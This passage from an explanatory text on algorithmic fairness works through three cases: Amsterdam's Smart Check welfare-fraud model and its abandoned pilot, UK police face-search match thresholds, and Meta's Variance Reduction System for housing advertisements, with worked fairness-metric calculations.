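Three of the four measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants. The fourth, the false discovery rate, is worse for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags on them were more often mistakes.

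The figures also imply each group's base rate, the share of applications that were worth investigating. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who should not have been flagged. Applicants who should not have been flagged therefore made up 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, of the Dutch group, so its base rate was 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, and a base rate of 60%.

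Both base rates are implausibly high for ordinary applicants, since caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population. They fit the training data better, where more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", so they probably describe a sample of suspicious cases.

### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

The four cells of a confusion matrix link these measures. Let *p* be the base rate and TPR the true positive rate, the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Correct flags then make up *p* × TPR of the group and wrong flags (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Among the flagged applications, the ratio of wrong to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives:

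$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

For Dutch applicants, correct flags make up 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% of the group, so the TPR is 20.88 ÷ 47, or 44%. The right-hand side is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 26%, which matches the published figure. For non-Dutch applicants, the TPR is 59% and the right-hand side is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 44%.

If the city had required equal PPV and equal TPR for both groups, only the first factor would have differed between them. At these base rates, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have had to be 1.48 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.67, times the Dutch rate. If the city had instead required equal false positive and true positive rates, say 30% and 55%, the false discovery rates would have been 38% for Dutch and 27% for non-Dutch applicants, a gap of 11 points compared with the original six.

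Alexandra Chouldechova derived the identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about three fairness conditions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The first condition is that a score means the same thing in every group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the predicted property. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who don't have it do too. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

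These results apply to the measured base rates. If investigators had wrongly labelled more non-Dutch people as investigation-worthy, which Lighthouse considers possible, the true base rates would be closer together than 47% and 60%. The conflict between metrics would then be partly due to labelling errors.

The city's metric would have shown no bias if the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group. But the people who should not have been flagged made up 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants, so a non-Dutch person with a sound application would have been more likely to be flagged, with a false positive rate of 35% compared with 26%. This difference nearly disappears when faulty applications are rare. If 5% of applications in one group and 8% in the other were faulty, wrongly flagging equal shares of the two groups would give false positive rates within about 3% of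 each other. The choice between the two metrics therefore mattered much more in this sample than it would for ordinary applicants.

### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse compares fairness metrics to a game of whack-a-mole, saying that if base rates differ, reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. This is a stronger claim than the theorems support, since they rule out equality on all the metrics at once but not smaller gaps on all of them.

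A perfect model is a counterexample. It would have no false positives, so the gaps in the false positive rate and the false discovery rate would both be zero. It would flag 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants, a gap of 13 points instead of the original 18.

An imperfect model can also reduce all three gaps. Take 1,000 applicants from each group, and suppose that a better model correctly flags 250 Dutch and 350 non-Dutch people and wrongly flags 120 and 140:

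| Gap between the groups | Original model | Hypothetical better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18 points | 12 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 4 points |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 12 points |

The journalists' claim is closer to the truth when a developer adjusts a model without improving its predictions. The city could have lowered the threshold for Dutch applicants until the false positive rates matched. The additional applicants flagged would have had lower scores, so their applications would normally have been less likely to be faulty. This would have raised the Dutch false discovery rate, which was already the higher one. But the gap in the share of applicants flagged would have narrowed, so only one of the other two gaps would have grown.

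### Reweighting the training data

The city corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. In the standard version of the method, a developer calculates how many examples each combination of group and label would contain if the two were unrelated. Each example's weight is that number divided by the actual number of examples in its combination.

The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 past investigations, of which 510 were investigation-worthy:

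| Group and label | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

Weighting changes the share of investigation-worthy cases from 45% in the Western group and 60% in the non-Western group to 51% in both. Training then penalises a mistake on a non-Western person with a sound application 1.23 times as heavily as an unweighted mistake. Features that were predictive mainly because they were associated with nationality become much less useful. The weights depend on nationality, but the finished model does not need it as an input.

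Amsterdam changed the weights in these directions. Lighthouse's analysis confirms that the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city did not try to correct other biases, and men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before.

The correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap too. Lighthouse calls both effects unavoidable. There is a mathematical reason to expect the first, at least for a model that has not become more accurate, but no theorem links fairness between nationalities to unfairness towards parents. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis, so it could not have noticed or corrected the effect on parents.

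Accuracy did not seem to suffer, since internal tests showed that the model was 20% better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. Based on such results, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still contained that statement after its last update in September 2025, although it marks the model as out of use.

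### The pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the City of Amsterdam gives April to August in its project summary.

This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both differences reversed those of the original model. Lighthouse also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, although the city had built the model to reduce it, and flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers.

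The city's summary is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of performance is more convincing because it uses confusion matrices for each group, while the summary gives no figures. But the city supplied those matrices, and could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods' bias on the same applications.

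At least some of the bias results can reasonably be called "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. The difference of 2.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about three points, so it could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would be 4.4 points, just above its margin of error. Either way, the city could not show that the model was fair, which was its condition for continuing.

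### Possible causes of the failure

A badly set threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, so a score of 0.56 did not mean a 56% chance that an ordinary applicant did. If half the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a chance of about 9%. The threshold would have to be about 0.94 for the chance to be 56%. This calculation assumes that faulty applications look the same in both populations, and that sound ones do too. That is doubtful, because somebody had already found the training cases suspicious.

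Lighthouse considers this problem easy to fix by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but missed more faulty applications. It would not necessarily have removed the bias, because flagging fewer people does not reliably change which groups they come from.

Distribution shift could explain the reversal. The weights compensated for the link between nationality and faulty applications in past investigations. If that link was weaker among applicants in 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected and moved the errors to Dutch applicants. Another city project shows how much measured bias can depend on which cases are in the test set. In City of Amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, developers replaced a test set with one that mixed old and new cases. Their measure of the differences in false positive rates between groups fell from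 0.40 to 0.16, while the model's performance stayed the same.

The labels may also have contributed. The city admitted that deciding whether an application was "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, and employees made the same kind of judgment about applications flagged in the pilot. If they were more lenient towards women and Dutch nationals, they would have recorded more of the flags on those groups as mistakes. The caseworkers' earlier errors had affected the same two groups, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

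Small samples could have affected the training as well as the pilot. Dividing the 3,400 cases by nationality and label leaves few examples of many kinds of applicant, so the weights and curves may partly have reflected chance patterns in the data.

These causes may have acted together, and the pilot was not designed to separate them. Controlled experiments can change the population while keeping the labels fixed, as researchers have done with image classifiers. In Amsterdam, several employees could have judged the same applications without knowing the model's result, which would at least have shown how consistent the labels were. The project manager wanted about 12 more months for testing and refinement but did not get them.

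### What explainability contributed

Neither the city's account nor the journalists' compares Smart Check with a more complex model, so it is unclear whether choosing an interpretable model reduced accuracy. The clearest benefit of interpretability was that outsiders could discuss the model's features. The city presented the model to a council of welfare clients and their advocates, and removed variables they objected to, including age. The journalists could use the disclosed model to see how it would score a hypothetical applicant.

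Smart Check was explainable throughout, including when it was biased, but its curves could not show whether it was fair. A curve for the number of addresses shows how many points a third address adds, but not how many non-Dutch applicants have three addresses or how many of them have sound applications. The city discovered the bias by calculating error rates for each group, which it could have done for a black-box model too. The curves also could not show whether the labels were right or whether the next year's applicants would resemble the last.

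Showing employees the reasons for a flag could help them reject a bad flag, but it could also make the model more persuasive. The city wrote work instructions and trained employees so that they would not trust the model too much.

### Objections and the decision to stop

The Participatieraad, a welfare clients' council of up to 15 members, advised the city on work and income. It first discussed the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment because it believed that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights without adding enough value. It argued that analysing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

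Removing variables addressed only part of this criticism. Even a model that satisfied the city's fairness metric exactly would have processed everyone's data to find a small number of cases. The project manager doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and attributed its opposition partly to emotion and fear of another scandal. But the council's argument about proportionality applied even to an unbiased model.

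Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave it in place for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postal codes. This problem has no complete technical solution, because samples become too small as the groups being tested get smaller. In early November 2023 he recommended that the city stop using the model, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not sufficiently shown that it was needed.

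Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot later that month because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Members of the city council supported the decision the following April. They had learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

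Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision with consequences for fairness. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

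## British police face searches and the match threshold

British police can search a national database of custody photographs by face. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software wrongly matched women, Black people and people aged 40 and under more often than others. The chiefs could reduce these gaps without retraining the model by raising one number, the match threshold. They raised it, but restored the old setting a month later because searches were producing fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed the reversal from police documents.

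### How a search works

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown suspect from a source such as CCTV or a doorbell camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every photograph in the Police National Database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the software's test results, the database holds about 19 million custody photographs and is searched about 25,000 times a month. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a lower figure for the database's size, over 16.5 million records.

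The software returns the highest-scoring photographs. One setting limits how many it returns, and the threshold sets the minimum score. Without a threshold, every search returns a full list, even if the suspect has never been arrested and so everyone on the list is the wrong person. A high threshold leaves the list empty in most such cases, but it also removes some correct matches, because a blurred picture of someone may not closely resemble their custody photograph.

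A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image and may become a suspect. It rarely harms the person in the image, whom the police have not yet identified.

### The laboratory test

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software that police use, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results.

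The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, and 3,914 searches after removing the volunteer's own picture. Any result above the threshold in the second set was a false match. The false match rate, a false positive rate per search, is the share of these searches that returned anyone.

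With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Applying a threshold gave these results:

| Threshold | Correct matches found | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. It was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. People aged 21 to 29 had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The worst result appears only when sex and ethnicity are considered together. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%.

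At a threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappeared, but the rate of correct matches began to differ between groups. The software found 99% of the Asian men who were in the database and 83% of the Black men. A missed match does little harm to the suspect, though it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

The Home Office and the police refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the government's *Summary* states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting". In the laboratory's table, a rate that high is possible only at a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups were large.

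The rates in real searches probably differ. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each probe image many more chances to resemble a stranger. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% against 180,000 photographs would become about 19% against 19 million. The gaps between groups would change too, because people are most often confused with others of the same sex and ethnicity, and the real database is unlikely to hold equal numbers from each group.

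### Gap or ratio

Raising the threshold can make a system look fairer on one measure and less fair on another. Suppose that when a suspect is not in the database, the highest score in the search follows a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, the curve is centred on 0 for group A and on 0.5 for group B. The false match rate at threshold *t* is the part of the curve above *t*:

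$$\text{False match rate} = 1 - \Phi(t - \mu)$$

Here μ is the centre of the group's curve, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 has this effect:

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 6.68% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 0.02 points | 7.3 |

The gap almost vanishes because both rates approach zero. The ratio grows because the tail of a bell curve shrinks by a larger factor with each step away from the centre, and the threshold is always half a standard deviation further out for group A. In 25,000 searches for each group, the lower threshold would produce about 570 false matches for A and 1,670 for B. The higher threshold would produce about one for A and six for B.

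Cognitec's results follow the same pattern:

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 57 points | 5 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35 points | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10 points | about 100 |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1 point | undefined |

The ratio of about 100 at a threshold of 0.80 featured in press coverage, but it is very imprecise. The rate for white women probably reflects a single false match in roughly 800 searches, so a second false match would have halved the ratio.

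A fairness rule that used only the ratio would favour the 0.70 setting, at which most searches for a Black woman who is not in the database would return somebody else. A better rule would limit the false match rate of the worst-affected group. This would also limit the gap between groups, which cannot be larger than the highest rate. The ratio is still useful for diagnosis, since a high ratio suggests the software distinguishes some people's faces less well than others'.

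People who prefer the ratio usually judge fairness by how a burden is shared. If six of every seven wrongly listed people belong to one group, that group has a legitimate complaint even when such errors are rare. Small rates also add up over 300,000 searches a year. The gap fits better with the aim of reducing the number of people harmed. Both views are reasonable, but either measure can improve when a change harms more people in both groups. For example, removing the threshold would raise both false match rates to 100%, making the gap zero and the ratio one. A limit on the worst-affected group's rate would prevent this.

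Who appears on the lists also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results at a threshold of 0.70 to match arrests in England and Wales, where white men accounted for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. After reweighting, white men made up 29% of the top false candidates and Black women 9%. With equal numbers of searches for each group, white men made up 4% and Black women 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

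### Raising and restoring the threshold

The Home Office had earlier signs of the problem. It upgraded the search algorithm in 2021 and found in tests the next year that correct matches had increased sevenfold. The tests also showed more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. Research in 2018 had already suggested that face recognition works better on men.

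After police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but reported "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

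The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the test results with a consultation on new facial recognition laws. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of it only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

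### How many lost matches were correct?

The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, a drop of 42 in every 100 searches. A possible match is only a photograph that scored above the threshold, so the drop does not measure how many suspects the police could no longer identify. Calculating that number requires the false discovery rate, which depends partly on how often suspects are in the database.

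The laboratory's results suggest that few of the lost matches were correct. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches found from 99.0% to 91.9%, a loss of about one in 14. If the police made a similar change, and all 14 remaining results per 100 searches were correct, the old setting would have found about 15 correct matches, so only about one of the 42 lost results would have been the right person.

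That estimate could be far too low, because poor pictures reduce the scores of correct matches. If the higher threshold kept only a third of them, the old setting would have found 42 correct matches per 100 searches, and 28 of the 42 lost results would have been correct. That would make the police case for the reversal much stronger.

Scottish police facial recognition has a match rate of 2%, which suggests that most results there are not useful. Biometric Update reports in *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* that inspectors found many custody photographs too poor for reliable matching. Forces may count matches differently, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 56% figure.

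The police could have settled the question by running the same few hundred searches at both thresholds and recording which matches later evidence confirmed. The published figures do not include this comparison, and a month was probably too short for many investigations to finish.

### Human review and its critics

The Home Office's main defence is that the software does not make decisions. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence. Officers treat the result as intelligence and cannot use it as proof. The searches can also identify missing or dead people when other methods would not work.

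The police had another reason to want more results. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the police inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the database before closing a case. An operator can reject a false match in minutes, but a missed match can leave a violent offender free.

The laboratory did not test human review, so its results cannot show how many false matches operators catch. Catching them is hard because every face on the list was selected for its resemblance to the suspect. Even if operators made no mistakes, they would still examine some groups' photographs more often than others'.

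By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these database searches, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), representing the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". POST notes that in January 2026 police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case involving retrospective face recognition. Wrongful arrests are an incomplete measure of harm, since nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

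Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police had a stronger argument than convenience if many of the lost matches were correct. But they were responsible for showing this, and they could not do so with a count of possible matches. They could also have kept the lower threshold only for the most serious crimes, which would have exposed fewer people to false matches.

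### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia uses a different scale, so its scores are not comparable with Cognitec's.

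Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no wrong one scored more than 3,051. With any threshold between those values, the software found every volunteer and made no false matches, so error rates did not differ between groups. With Cognitec's software, the two sets of scores overlapped, so every threshold produced some errors.

Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,212, the false match rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, a ratio of about 3.5, compared with 100 for Cognitec at 0.80. The overall false match rates were similar, at 2% and 2.7% for Cognitec. At a much higher threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 98% of Asian men and 90% of Black women.

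The old software therefore caused part of the conflict between fairness and finding suspects. Cognitec's version 5.5 was not on the Pareto frontier, in the sense used earlier for image classifiers. A newer version from the same company might also have helped. The police were using 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

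Idemia's algorithm is less certain to perform perfectly in use. Poor images lower the scores of correct matches, and a larger database raises the highest score of a wrong match, so the two sets of scores may overlap in real searches. The test also included only about 590 searches for Black women who had no correct match in the database. Even with no errors in that many independent searches, the actual false match rate for this group could be as high as 0.5%.

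In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the government promises to monitor the service's fairness but leaves national changes to the settings to the police as "operational policy". If the new system produces too few leads, the police could therefore lower its threshold, as they did in 2024.

### Developments in 2026

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement algorithm to be operational in 2026, but *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), published in November, gives 2027 as the earliest date for forces to adopt it. The announcement also calls the algorithm "without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory's finding of no gaps within a range of thresholds.

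In August the ICO's audits of police face recognition found compliance "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO asked for better training, clearer records and proper sources for the images in retrospective searches.

The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the database searches. By mid-November inspectors had published findings covering 291,341 searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software. CaraComp recommends that a second trained person confirm each match and that police keep a written record of their checks.

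The government now plans a new regulator and a law on police use of biometrics. If a force breaks the rules, the regulator could ask a court to stop it from using a technology. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics, supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

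The government also wants independent testing of police technology for bias by age, sex and race, but its announcement names no metric, limit or threshold for the test. The same software could pass or fail depending on those details. For example, the laboratory found statistically significant differences between groups in false matches by Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.85.

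## Meta's housing advertisements and a numerical fairness target

In June 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a US housing discrimination case by agreeing to change how it chooses who sees housing advertisements. It later agreed with the Justice Department on a fairness metric, numerical limits and deadlines, which a court made binding. Meta met the limits, but independent researchers then found that its method made advertisements reach fewer people for the same money.

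### The case

Discrimination can enter online advertising through targeting or delivery. An advertiser can exclude a group when choosing whom to target. Even if the advertiser targets every adult in a city, Meta's software selects which of them see the advertisement, and Meta acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect how the advertisement reaches different groups. The company had already restricted targeting after an earlier settlement. Around that time, according to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), outside researchers began to identify problems with delivery.

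The government's complaint covered both stages. According to the Justice Department's January 2023 explanation, it alleged that the delivery algorithms relied partly on sex, race and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta also stopped using a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct delivery.

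The agreement is an unusually complete testable specification. It defines a metric, how to calculate it, the limits, and the population it covers (housing advertisements that finished running in a four-month period). It also provides for an outside reviewer and a judge to settle disputes. By contrast, the EU's AI Act leaves the metric and limit to the provider, and New York City's audits of hiring software produce published figures but have no pass mark.

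### Variance and coverage

An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions that this audience received from all advertisers in those 30 days. The group's delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the particular advertisement.

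Suppose a landlord targets a town where 10,000 women and 10,000 men are eligible to see the advertisement. In the past month, the women saw an average of 300 advertisements each and the men saw 200. The women received 3 million of the 5 million impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60%, although they are half the audience. If Meta shows the landlord's advertisement 1,200 times, including 804 times to women, the women's delivery ratio is 67%.

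The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios. With *E* for a group's eligible ratio and *D* for its delivery ratio:

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left| E_g - D_g \right|$$

The landlord's advertisement has a variance (not in the statistical sense) of ½ × (7% + 7%), or 7%. Meta would have to move that share of impressions, 84 of the 1,200, from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The calculation for race works the same way with four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

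Coverage is the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within a limit. From December 2023, for a limit of 10%, Meta had to reach coverage of at least 91.7% by sex and 81.0% by estimated race among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. For a limit of 5%, the targets were 84.5% by sex and 61.0% by estimated race. Meta also had to meet slightly lower targets for all advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

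Under these definitions, an advertisement can pass despite a large disparity. Suppose African Americans have an eligible ratio of 15% but receive 6% of the impressions, and the other nine points go to white users. The variance is 9%, so the advertisement passes, although African Americans received 60% fewer impressions than their eligible ratio implies. As with the false match rates in police face searches, a limit on the absolute difference can allow a large relative difference when one group is small.

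Calculating variance separately for sex and race also hides disparities between combinations of the two. For example, Black women, Black men, white women and white men might each make up a quarter of the eligible audience. If Meta showed an advertisement only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, both variances would be zero even though no Black woman would see it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, criticises the failure to account for these combinations and the lack of any target for disability or national origin, both of which the complaint had included.

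Ebadolahi also argues that a fairness goal should not depend on past ad delivery, but the eligible ratio does. If men in the example saw fewer advertisements because Meta's software had favoured women for other products, that imbalance became part of the standard. The weighting has a practical reason, though, because people who rarely open Facebook give Meta few chances to show them anything.

### How the system changes who sees an advertisement

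Whenever a user opens a page with space for an advertisement, Meta runs an auction. Each advertisement's total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, plus a quality score. These estimates can skew delivery. If Meta's model predicts that men are more likely to click on a golf advertisement, the advertisement wins more auctions for men even when the advertiser has targeted everyone.

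The VRS multiplies the bid by another number. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score worth $0.05. Its total value is $0.25, so it loses to a rival worth $0.28. If the VRS raises the bid by a fifth, the total becomes $0.29 and the housing advertisement wins. The VRS can also lower a bid so that an advertisement is shown less often to a group that has already received more than its eligible ratio.

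A machine-learning model sets the direction of each adjustment. It receives the latest measurement of variance and a list of numbers summarising the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce variance. Meta sets most bids automatically within the advertiser's budget, and does not tell advertisers what the VRS has changed or what the change cost.

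### Inferred race and privacy noise

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race from surname and postcode with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For race *r*, surname *s* and postcode area *z*, the standard formula is:

$$P(r \mid s, z) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(z \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(z \mid r')}$$

Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. A user with that surname lives in an area that is home to four in every 100,000 Black Americans but one in every 100,000 people from each of the other groups. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the area gives weights of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 for Black, 0.6 for white and 0.05 for the rest. The probability that the user is Black is therefore 1.4 ÷ 2.05, or 68%. Meta assigns a race when the probability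 exceeds 50%, so it counts this user as African American.

Wrong guesses tend to hide disparities because they mix the groups together. If there were two groups and the method misclassified 20% of each, regardless of who saw the advertisement, every measured difference would be 60% of its true size. An advertisement with a true variance of 15% would have a measured variance of 9% and pass.

Meta also adds random noise to the counts of impressions for each estimated race. This technique, differential privacy, is meant to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the totals. The noise usually increases the measured variance, because the formula ignores the direction of a difference. If both ratios are really 50%, measurements of 48% and 52% each give a variance of 2%, so the errors do not cancel.

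Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, used synthetic data to measure the effect of the noise added to protect privacy. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, because many of the synthetic advertisements were close to the limit. In 30 runs on the same advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. The noise could therefore make a compliant system appear to fail, and it made the result for any single advertisement unreliable.

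### The reviewer's results

Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Its fifth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024. The table compares it with the first report, for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Measure | Coverage target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Coverage target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
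|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target in both periods, including those for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Some impressions were missing from the calculation, for example because Meta did not know a user's postcode. When Guidehouse treated all the advertisements seriously affected by missing impressions as failures, the coverage figures fell by less than one percentage point and still met the targets.

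Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from Meta's totals for each advertisement, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms the arithmetic, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse had no data on individual users or impressions from the reporting period, so it created 10 million artificial users and 10,000 artificial advertisements to check Meta's sampling, race estimates and calculations. It found no bias in the sampling and only tiny differences in the race estimates.

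The reviewer accepted a 50% probability threshold for assigning race as consistent with established practice. On the artificial data, raising the threshold to 60% increased coverage at the 10% limit by about two percentage points and lowered it by a similar amount at the 5% limit. Meta's margins in the 2024 results were larger than these changes, so the choice of threshold probably did not decide whether Meta passed.

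Guidehouse did not run test advertisements or receive information about costs. It could therefore verify whether Meta had met the agreed numerical target, but not whether more people had learned about housing.

### An independent experiment

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the VRS from outside by buying advertisements. They ran each one twice, once labelled as housing, which switched the VRS on, and once without the label. Leaving a real housing advertisement unlabelled would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six non-housing advertisements: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

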